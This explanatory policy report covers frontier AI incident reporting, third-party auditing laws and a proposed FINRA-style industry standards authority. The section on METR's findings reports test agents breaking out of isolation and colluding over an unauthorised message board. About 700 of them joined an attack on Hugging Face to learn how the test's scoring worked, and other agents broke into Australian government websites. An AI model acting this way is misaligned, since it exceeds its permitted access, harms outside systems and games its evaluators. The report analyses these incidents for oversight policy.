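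A reporting deadline would not have shortened the longest delay, the nearly eight weeks between the breach and the latest date by which OpenAI had discovered it. The company found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face in July had led it to search its old records. A duty to monitor agents with internet access would have addressed this delay more directly than a duty to report. Australia's plan includes a version of this monitoring duty, since companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development.

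An early report might also have helped people outside Australia. If OpenAI had noticed in June that an agent was breaking into websites to complete a research task, and had reported it to a body that warned other developers, those developers could have checked their own agents for the same behaviour. They might have found nothing, but NASA's system exists to give people the chance to make such checks.

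### Candour and punishment

The Rapid Review recommended that the government explore both protections for companies that report incidents and a new criminal offence. The protections would encourage companies to be open, but the offence would give them more to lose by admitting what happened.

Australia already has limited use protections, which restrict how the government can use information that an organisation volunteers about a cyber incident. In October a parliamentary committee recommended expanding them so that some of what a frontier AI company voluntarily disclosed could not later be used against it in enforcement. Piper Alderman notes that the government's November announcement did not mention this, though Recommendation 4 leaves the possibility open.

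The argument for protecting companies that report incidents is strongest where the victim would never have noticed otherwise. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. With the attack already public, OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. But the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email, and OpenAI would have been more tempted to stay silent if it had expected to be prosecuted for sending it.

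The argument against protection is that these are very large companies, and a promise of leniency may give them less reason to avoid harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run them to be criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine the companies enough. California's $1 million limit on penalties gives his view some support. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty over Medicare. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no existing law, but the Australian police had said only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

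OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Their support is encouraging, although they gave it before anyone had settled the penalties.

A rule based on NASA's arrangement could protect what a developer disclosed about a near miss, unless the developer had acted deliberately, reported late or caused serious harm. Australia could also have its AI Safety Institute receive reports of near misses, with serious incidents going to the regulator. That would work only if the regulator could not demand the Institute's files at will, which the plan does not address.

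Anonymity is harder to provide in frontier AI than in aviation. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year, which helps it hide the identity of any one pilot. There are only about five leading AI developers, so if one reported that its agent had broken out of a test and attacked another company, most people in the field would know which developer it was. Protection for companies would therefore have to come from limits on how officials use a report. Anonymity is more realistic for individual engineers, at least at a large company where many people can see the same records. An engineer who noticed an agent probing a government website could then tell a neutral body without waiting for the company's lawyers, but staff at frontier developers have no such channel with a track record like NASA's.

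### What METR found in OpenAI's records

*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note on the legal risks by the law firm Sparke Helmore, dates OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face attack to 21 July. OpenAI attributed the attack to an agent. METR published a much stranger account on 26 August, after its staff visited OpenAI.

About 1,200 agents had taken part in the test, supposedly in isolation from each other. METR reported that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

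These findings affect what a developer should do next. If a single agent had searched for an answer key, OpenAI could have moved the key somewhere safer. Moving the key would not stop agents from trying to work out how they are scored, or prevent hundreds of supposedly separate agents from working together. Other developers who run large groups of agents also need to know that isolation can fail in this way. A brief incident notice would probably have left out most of these findings, and OpenAI might not have read the messages as METR did.

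METR's work resembles an NTSB investigation more than an ASRS report, except that the NTSB has legal powers to obtain evidence, while METR depended on OpenAI's permission. METR also investigated an attack that was already public. Outside investigators with this kind of access can test a developer's explanation of a known incident, but they will not uncover unknown ones unless they can also search records from ordinary weeks. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could examine its own server, but could not see from there what the agent had reasoned or how many other agents had tried something similar.

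### Many channels or one database

A developer whose agent breaks into systems in several places may soon have to notify California, New York, the European Union and Australia, each with its own definitions and deadline. Filing these notices takes time away from the people trying to contain the incident. Each authority also receives only some of the reports. NASA's analysts sometimes need many reports before they can recognise what NASA calls "weak signals", and no single state is likely to receive enough AI reports for that.

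Using several channels does prevent one inattentive recipient from losing a report. If OpenAI had also been required to write to Australia's AI Safety Institute, someone there might have read the email on the first day. A single database would also be a very attractive target because it would hold descriptions of unrepaired flaws in both AI models and the systems they had attacked. If its operator became slow or gave in to political pressure, all countries would lose their warnings at the same time.

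A common form could provide most of the benefits of a shared database. The developer would complete it once and send it to every authority entitled to it. Each authority would keep its own copy and its own enforcement powers. It would also send a version without names or working attack methods to a common collection that analysts could search. The authorities would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, which is the hardest part because California counts mainly deaths and disasters, while Australia is considering near misses.

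Some governments have begun to discuss AI incident reporting. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, came out of a meeting of about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. They will also study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, and signatories agreed to put non-sensitive evaluation results in a common public repository. The repository is for test results, so the Call does not yet create a shared incident database.

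BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, lists six countries that signed the Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The leaders of Britain and Japan attended the meeting, but their countries are not on BetaKit's list. The Call remains open to new signatories.

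The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). For incident reporting, the missing signatures may matter more than the missing penalties, since ASRS cannot penalise anyone either. Pilots report to ASRS because the American regulator waives some penalties in return, and no government that signed in Paris can waive an American penalty for OpenAI or Anthropic.

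## Competing private auditors of AI developers

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access. Several American legislatures want outside checks to become routine, with private auditors competing for developers' business. In most of these plans the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

### How a regulatory market would work

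The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers must hire one of these regulators, which are called independent verification organisations, or verifiers. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a related scheme that he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

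Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that legal rules soon go out of date. A verifier could change its tests as the technology changed, and competition would reward verifiers that found faster or more accurate tests.

Suppose a government decides that no model should give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and licenses three verifiers. A developer with a new model compares their methods, fees and speed, and hires one. The verifier has its own requirements, perhaps a trial with volunteers and a month of attacks on the safeguards. It finds that the model reveals a dangerous step when a user asks in a roundabout way, and it withholds its certificate until the developer fixes this. It keeps testing after release, because the developer may change the model. The government mostly supervises the verifier. If models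 the verifier certified keep failing, the government withdraws its licence, and its clients have to find another verifier.

The government may struggle to tell a lax verifier from a strict one, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a lax verifier has three clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is about 74 per cent. If a strict verifier also has three clients, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, it is about 97 per cent. Both verifiers would probably have clean records after a decade, so the government would need more frequent evidence, such as the results of repeating some of the verifiers' tests.

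A regulator might hesitate to withdraw a verifier's licence if few others could replace it. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the number of large international accounting firms fell from five to four, and losing another would leave some companies with hardly any choice. A market with only three or four qualified AI verifiers would have this problem from the start.

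### What the new laws require

No American law yet contains all of this design. Illinois will require large developers to have audits but will not approve the auditors. California will approve auditors, but hiring one will be voluntary.

| | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves auditors? | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers every year | No public body | 1 January 2028 |
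| California, SB 813 | No | A state agency designates verifiers | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | No | The same agency registers auditors | 1 January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, very large frontier developers | The federal government licenses verifiers | None, still a bill |

Illinois' governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that it goes further than the California and New York laws on incident reporting by requiring an annual audit. That month, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only American AI law with such a requirement.

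The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor checks whether they have done so and assesses their internal controls. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds and the security of model weights, but the developer writes it. A company with modest commitments could therefore pass more easily than one that promised much more and fell slightly short.

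The auditor gets a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, a right METR never had at OpenAI, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may also redact the copy it sends to the state. Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology, puts the penalties for breaking the law at up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

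Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer hires an auditor every year, so a firm that writes a harsh report may not get the next contract.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cyber security. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. California will thus judge whether a verifier is competent and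 independent, but the law does not set the safety outcome that Hadfield's design depends on.

A developer gains little by hiring a designated verifier. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under the earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from whoever granted it most readily. The signed law avoids this danger, but few developers may volunteer to be audited.

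AB 1405 deals with auditors in general. From 2029, the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone not on a public registry from selling or conducting certain audits. It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with California law, which probably include checks on the safety frameworks that large developers must already publish. An auditor can register without an examination by submitting its procedures, any certifications and a description of its services in no more than 500 words.

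The rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors cannot audit their own work, and for a year they cannot assign a former employee of the developer to examine matters that person was responsible for. Their reports must list anything in scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the signed law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

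An auditor that California struck off could still offer its services in Illinois, but might find it harder to show the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. Other states are moving more slowly. Virginia is studying the idea, and Connecticut has created a pilot under which it may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them.

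The federal proposal comes closest to Hadfield's design. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July as a revision of an earlier draft. It would require very large developers to undergo continuing assessments by licensed verifiers, who would judge whether the developers' frameworks adequately reduced catastrophic risk. The bill sets that public standard but lets the verifiers choose their methods, and the government could revoke their licences. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still before House committees in September.

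BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, notes that the bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The override could displace the Illinois audit before it had produced many reports. The Commerce Department had to stretch export controls to restrict Fable 5 in June, and the bill would give it a power written for such cases. In California, independent monitors are also only a proposal, made in a report of 18 November 2026.

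### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, before any of these laws had passed, explains why an audit needs more than a developer's public documents. Most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Readers often cannot tell exactly how the developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. When developers share more, they usually negotiate one-off contracts whose terms few outsiders see, and they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

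*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how strong an audit is. At the first, which the paper treats as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and examines the company as a whole. The third and fourth go further, and at the fourth the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It considers the top two unachievable with present techniques and organisations.

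A developer might claim that it would notice if any of its agents tried to leave a test environment. At the first level, an auditor might read the developer's test results and try to get past the monitor on one system. At the second level, the auditor might also interview the staff who receive the alerts, examine how they handled earlier ones and ask which internal agents the monitor doesn't cover. At the fourth level, the auditor would have to show that the records were complete and that nobody had prepared a special set for the visit.

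The Illinois audit has some features of the second level, including access to private material and a review of the company's internal controls. But the law doesn't name a level, so two auditors could comply with it while doing very different amounts of checking. Requiring each report to state the audit's level would help buyers and officials compare reports.

Audits also go out of date. A change to a model or its surrounding software can make a conclusion misleading within days, so the paper recommends that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. It proposes occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, along with two things an annual audit would not provide: automatic checks on the company's products, and extra reviews after a release or a serious incident.

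Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. They know this work at first hand, but their organisations would also gain from a larger market for audits. The paper's description of the gaps is more persuasive than a general claim that the market would work, because outsiders can check much of the description against developers' published reports.

### Auditors inside the company

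An embedded evaluator can follow up a surprising answer by speaking in person with the engineer who built the system. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding lets evaluators examine risks that can't be seen through a public interface, such as what a company's agents can do on its own network. Sensitive material can also stay on the company's premises, although embedded evaluators are more likely to come across trade secrets unrelated to their work.

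The early examples show that audits depend heavily on the terms auditors work under. At OpenAI, METR's team had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and it had so much material to review that it had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators first examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. They say evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refuses a request should explain why. Assessment should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive material from a report but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluator would tell readers if the missing material affected the conclusions.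 Serious problems that the developer left unresolved would go to its board and, as the practice matured, to a government body.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, an arrangement he described as ongoing. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support without promising the same.

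OpenAI's November agreements met some of these recommendations. Apollo Research's terms, for example, protect unfavourable findings. But evaluators have less access than an employee when the company controls their interviews. The company can also choose not to renew an agreement, so a developer could make the same promises to every evaluator and still keep only those it found comfortable to work with.

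A long stay can also weaken an evaluator's independence, because someone who works beside the same engineers every day may come to rely on their goodwill or hope for a job at the company. Rotating staff would reduce this risk, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

### Will a paid auditor be lenient?

The Institute for Law and AI regards payment by the developer as the main design flaw in the current proposals. If developers select and pay their verifiers, a verifier with high standards may lose business to one with lower standards. A developer also needs a pass from only one verifier, and that rule let the most flawed models through in the earlier example with three evaluators.

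The best direct evidence comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different way of hiring auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to have an environmental audit every year by an auditor they chose and paid. The state already licensed auditors and limited how many consecutive years they could work for the same plant.

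The economists worked with the state regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They assigned about half the plants at random to a new system and left the others with the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- auditors received a flat fee from a common pool instead of from the plant
- independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of their readings
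- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The technicians also measured pollution at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the technicians found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

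Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

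These results are strong evidence against relying on a licence alone, because Gujarat's auditors were licensed. They also show that auditors can be lenient simply because they want to be rehired, even if they aren't paid for a particular result. The laws in Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the findings, but still let the developer choose a different auditor next time.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Repeat measurements may be the hardest to copy in AI evaluation. A technician can measure the same chimney again a few days later and get a comparable number, but a second AI evaluator may get a different score because it used better prompts, as the government institutes found in their joint tests. That difference would not prove that the first evaluator had been lenient.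 To check the first result, the second evaluator would need the same version of the model and a full record of the first test.

Random assignment is also harder when there are few evaluators and their skills differ. A lottery might assign a cyber security team to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses, and the team would be independent but unable to test the model properly. The organiser could draw lots among the teams qualified to test for each danger, although for some dangers there might be only one or two. The consortium that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have assigned evaluators by specialism and fixed their fees, which is close to the Gujarat system.

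Supporters of verifiers reply that the licence can do more than Gujarat's did. Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act holds developers and verifiers to the same public standard, lets verifiers improve their methods, and allows the government to revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. A verifier that expected to lose its whole business over one false certificate would have good reason to resist a client. This reply is sound if the government finds the false certificates. In Gujarat nobody had looked for them systematically until independent technicians revealed how many there were. A licensing office whose staff could not retest frontier models would be in much the same position as Gujarat's regulator before the experiment.

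Evaluators that do not depend on developers' fees are less exposed to this pressure, but a developer can still stop inviting them to test its unreleased models, leaving them with nothing to publish about those models.

### Insurance as an alternative

The Institute for Law and AI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the people who assess the risk have their own money at stake. An auditor that underestimates the risk still collects its fee, but an insurer that does so can lose money. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage that the developer would have to pay for. The insurer has to charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If it accepts a flattering report and puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, it may charge only $2 million and lose $18 million a year on average.

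An insurer might hire the same evaluators that developers hire now, but their client would then be a company that loses money if they understate the risks. Developers would still shop around for a low premium, but an insurer that undercut its competitors by ignoring danger would lose money on claims.

Insurance works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough for an insurer to pay. If a model caused $200 billion in damage and its insurer had only $10 billion, the insurer would go bankrupt and victims would not receive most of their compensation. Because the insurer could not lose more than $10 billion, it would have little reason to spend money on preventing the larger disaster. The most serious dangers that evaluators look for could cause losses greater than an insurer can pay. Insurance would also cover only harm for which a court would hold the developer liable, and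 a victim may be unable to prove that a model contributed to an attack.

Insurers have been reluctant to take on the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites their requests to exclude AI from existing cover and asks governments to approve or reject these quickly. It treats insurance as a reason for developers to have audits, and recommends that governments buy only from frontier companies with explicit cover for AI-related risks. Under this proposal, insurers and auditors would work together, which seems more practical for now than expecting insurers to replace auditors.

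### Who checks the auditors?

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that non-profit board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate programme would accredit auditors at several levels and for particular specialities, so that a firm qualified to review cyber security could not present itself as an expert on biological weapons.

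Singapore has planned a simpler scheme. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, intended to start accrediting testing firms in the third quarter of 2026. The scheme grew out of a trial that tested 30 AI applications in 14 sectors. The firms would mostly test systems used by hospitals, banks and other organisations, so accreditation would be weak evidence that they could evaluate a frontier model before release. The American industry's planned standards authority may also certify auditors.

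Every one of these remedies hands part of the work to a common body, though not always the same part.

| Remedy | What the common body takes over |
|---|---|
| Licensing or registration | Deciding who may audit |
| Random assignment and a common fund | Choosing each developer's auditor and paying the fee |
| Repeat tests | Running some of the tests again |
| An auditor of auditors | Setting methods and disciplining auditors |
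| Compulsory insurance | Setting the minimum cover and checking that insurers can pay |

None of them requires a power to stop a model's release. But if the law requires a developer to be audited, a body that can strike off its auditor can leave the developer unable to comply until it finds another. With only a handful of qualified firms, that could take months. The law could reduce this risk by letting the auditor finish its current work under supervision while it appeals.

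These tasks could be split among several bodies. One office could choose auditors by lot and pay them from a levy on developers, without seeing the auditors' reports. A government institute could repeat a sample of the tests, and a third body could hear complaints. Anyone trying to favour a developer would then have to influence more than one of these bodies. The institute would still need a legal right to access the models, which neither Illinois nor California gives it.

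## The proposed industry standards authority and its model, FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single body that would set test methods, run tests and eventually decide which frontier models could go on sale in the United States. It would do much of the work that the new state laws leave to competing auditors. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

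FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs and funds to set and enforce rules for its members. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. The version of the AI plan that emerged in September has no such overseer.

### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and enough computing power for large tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

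The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not anyone could download it. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which Hassabis expects to cover start-ups and universities. Illinois instead bases its thresholds on revenue and the computing power used in training. Benchmarks are better at identifying unusually capable small models, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. The people who choose the benchmarks would also be deciding which companies the body oversees.

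At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cyber security and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that affect national security. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them.

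Hassabis asks developers to hand over their models up to thirty days before release. A developer could do so a week before release and still be taking part, which would leave time for only light testing.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. It would thus begin as a coordinating body and acquire something close to an executive role. The essay does not say who would judge that the tests were good enough, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise timetable for making it compulsory, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

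Other technology executives mostly liked the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier models.

### Amodei's federal agency

Five weeks earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for a stronger role for government. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He says the law would have to guard against political favouritism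 and arbitrary decisions.

| | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above thresholds on chosen benchmarks | Those above a threshold of computing power |
| Who tests them | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects |
| Is testing compulsory? | Only after the tests have proved themselves | Yes, from the start |
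| What happens if a model fails | Eventually, the developer cannot release it in the United States | The government can block it or have it withdrawn |

Both plans would let private organisations do the testing, so they have more in common than the comparison with aviation suggests. Anthropic published a more detailed framework with Amodei's essay. Quartz (2026) puts the framework's computing threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the Illinois law. According to The Decoder, the framework would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, to prevent evaluator shopping.

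Amodei went further on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five rules he wants Congress to pass. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it. They would have to submit to testing by public agencies or licensed third parties, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could stop them training or using a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

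Altman has suggested another model, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes his plan as an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as an incentive to comply.

### How the plan lost its government overseer

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for such a body, which the SEC would oversee. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop the proposal. The US government had some reason to want a settled procedure, since it had just used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. Hassabis called that episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

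The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives a fuller account of the same report and attributes the lack of support to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

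The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, appeared on 24 September. It said that the three companies intended to found a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would have no government oversight.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). All the more specific details, including the body's title, its timetable, its independence from government and the reasons the order stalled, come from The Information's unnamed sources.

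According to those people, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought that the American government's institute, then called CAISI, lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work, but nobody had settled how to divide the testing. The group had discussed several candidates for senior posts, including Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies approached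 the former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan to be chief executive, whereas 李 reports that they had not yet formally approached some of the people on the list.

One news aggregator claimed that the companies formally announced the authority in October. No company or established news outlet appears to have confirmed this by 4 December 2026, so the authority is best treated as a plan. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still proposing that developers agree on common limits on their models' capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

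### How FINRA became the main regulator of American brokers

The SEC was created in 1934 and at first mainly policed the stock exchanges. Thousands of dealers traded shares outside the exchanges, or "over the counter", and many belonged to no organisation that could discipline them. In 1936 part of the industry set up a voluntary body, the Investment Bankers Conference, but it could not force anyone to follow its rules.

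Congress dealt with this gap in the Maloney Act of 1938, which let dealers form associations that would register with the SEC and write and enforce rules under its supervision. The SEC would have needed many more staff and branch offices to supervise every dealer itself. The Conference became the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which registered in 1939.

The Act allowed for several associations, but the NASD had no general competitor. Dealers did not have to join, but those that stayed out paid the same prices as the public, because the Act let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers normally gave each other. From the 1960s the SEC directly supervised firms that did not belong, until 1983, when Congress required nearly all of them to join a registered association, which in practice meant the NASD.

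The New York Stock Exchange continued to regulate its own members. Large brokers often belonged to both the exchange and the NASD, so they had two rulebooks and two sets of inspectors. In 2007 the NASD merged with the exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA. The merger removed much duplicated work, but also a second regulator that might have noticed what the first one missed.

Over about seventy years, the industry's authority became concentrated in one organisation, without the government having to abolish self-regulation. Each step had a practical reason. The law made it expensive for firms to stay outside, then made membership compulsory, and the largest firms had little reason to keep paying for two regulators.

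FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. It spends more than $1 billion a year, most of which it raises in fees from those firms. It writes rules, inspects firms, runs an arbitration service for customers with complaints, and can fine, suspend or expel its members. FINRA keeps the fines it collects, which make up a small part of its income, and publishes an account of how it spends them.

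The SEC can check FINRA's power. FINRA has to file its rule changes with the SEC, and most cannot take effect until the SEC approves them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's existing rules. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

In 2022, a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, for offences that included replacing a $100 annual account fee with a fee of $5,000 a month. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and began a faster procedure to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution did not allow a private company to use government power in this way.

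In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington partly sided with Alpine, deciding that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because an expelled broker might be out of business by the time it won its appeal. The court let FINRA's proceedings continue and made no final ruling on whether FINRA's structure was constitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

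The ruling matters for any AI body that Congress allows to refuse a release, because courts may require a public agency to review a refusal before it takes effect, at least where delaying the release could ruin a company. A slow review could also do great damage. Amodei says that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A developer that waited a year to overturn a mistaken refusal would lose its place in the market.

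### What the AI plan lacks

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A federal statute | An agreement between companies |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided, with Meta expected to stay outside at first |
| Government overseer | The SEC | None |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most changes | No outside approval |
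| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not specified |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified |

Expulsion is FINRA's strongest penalty because a firm generally cannot sell shares to the public unless it is a member. A developer that left the AI authority or was expelled from it could still sell its models. It might lose some customers, pay more for insurance or owe a penalty under a contract with the other members, but it might well accept those consequences.

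The authority would therefore resemble the Investment Bankers Conference of 1936 more than FINRA. The Conference could not compel anyone either, and it became effective only after Congress supported it with a statute and a regulator. An executive order could have set up a partnership and given it political backing, but FINRA's compulsory membership comes from Congress, and the SEC's authority covers securities, not AI models.

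### Would the founders control it?

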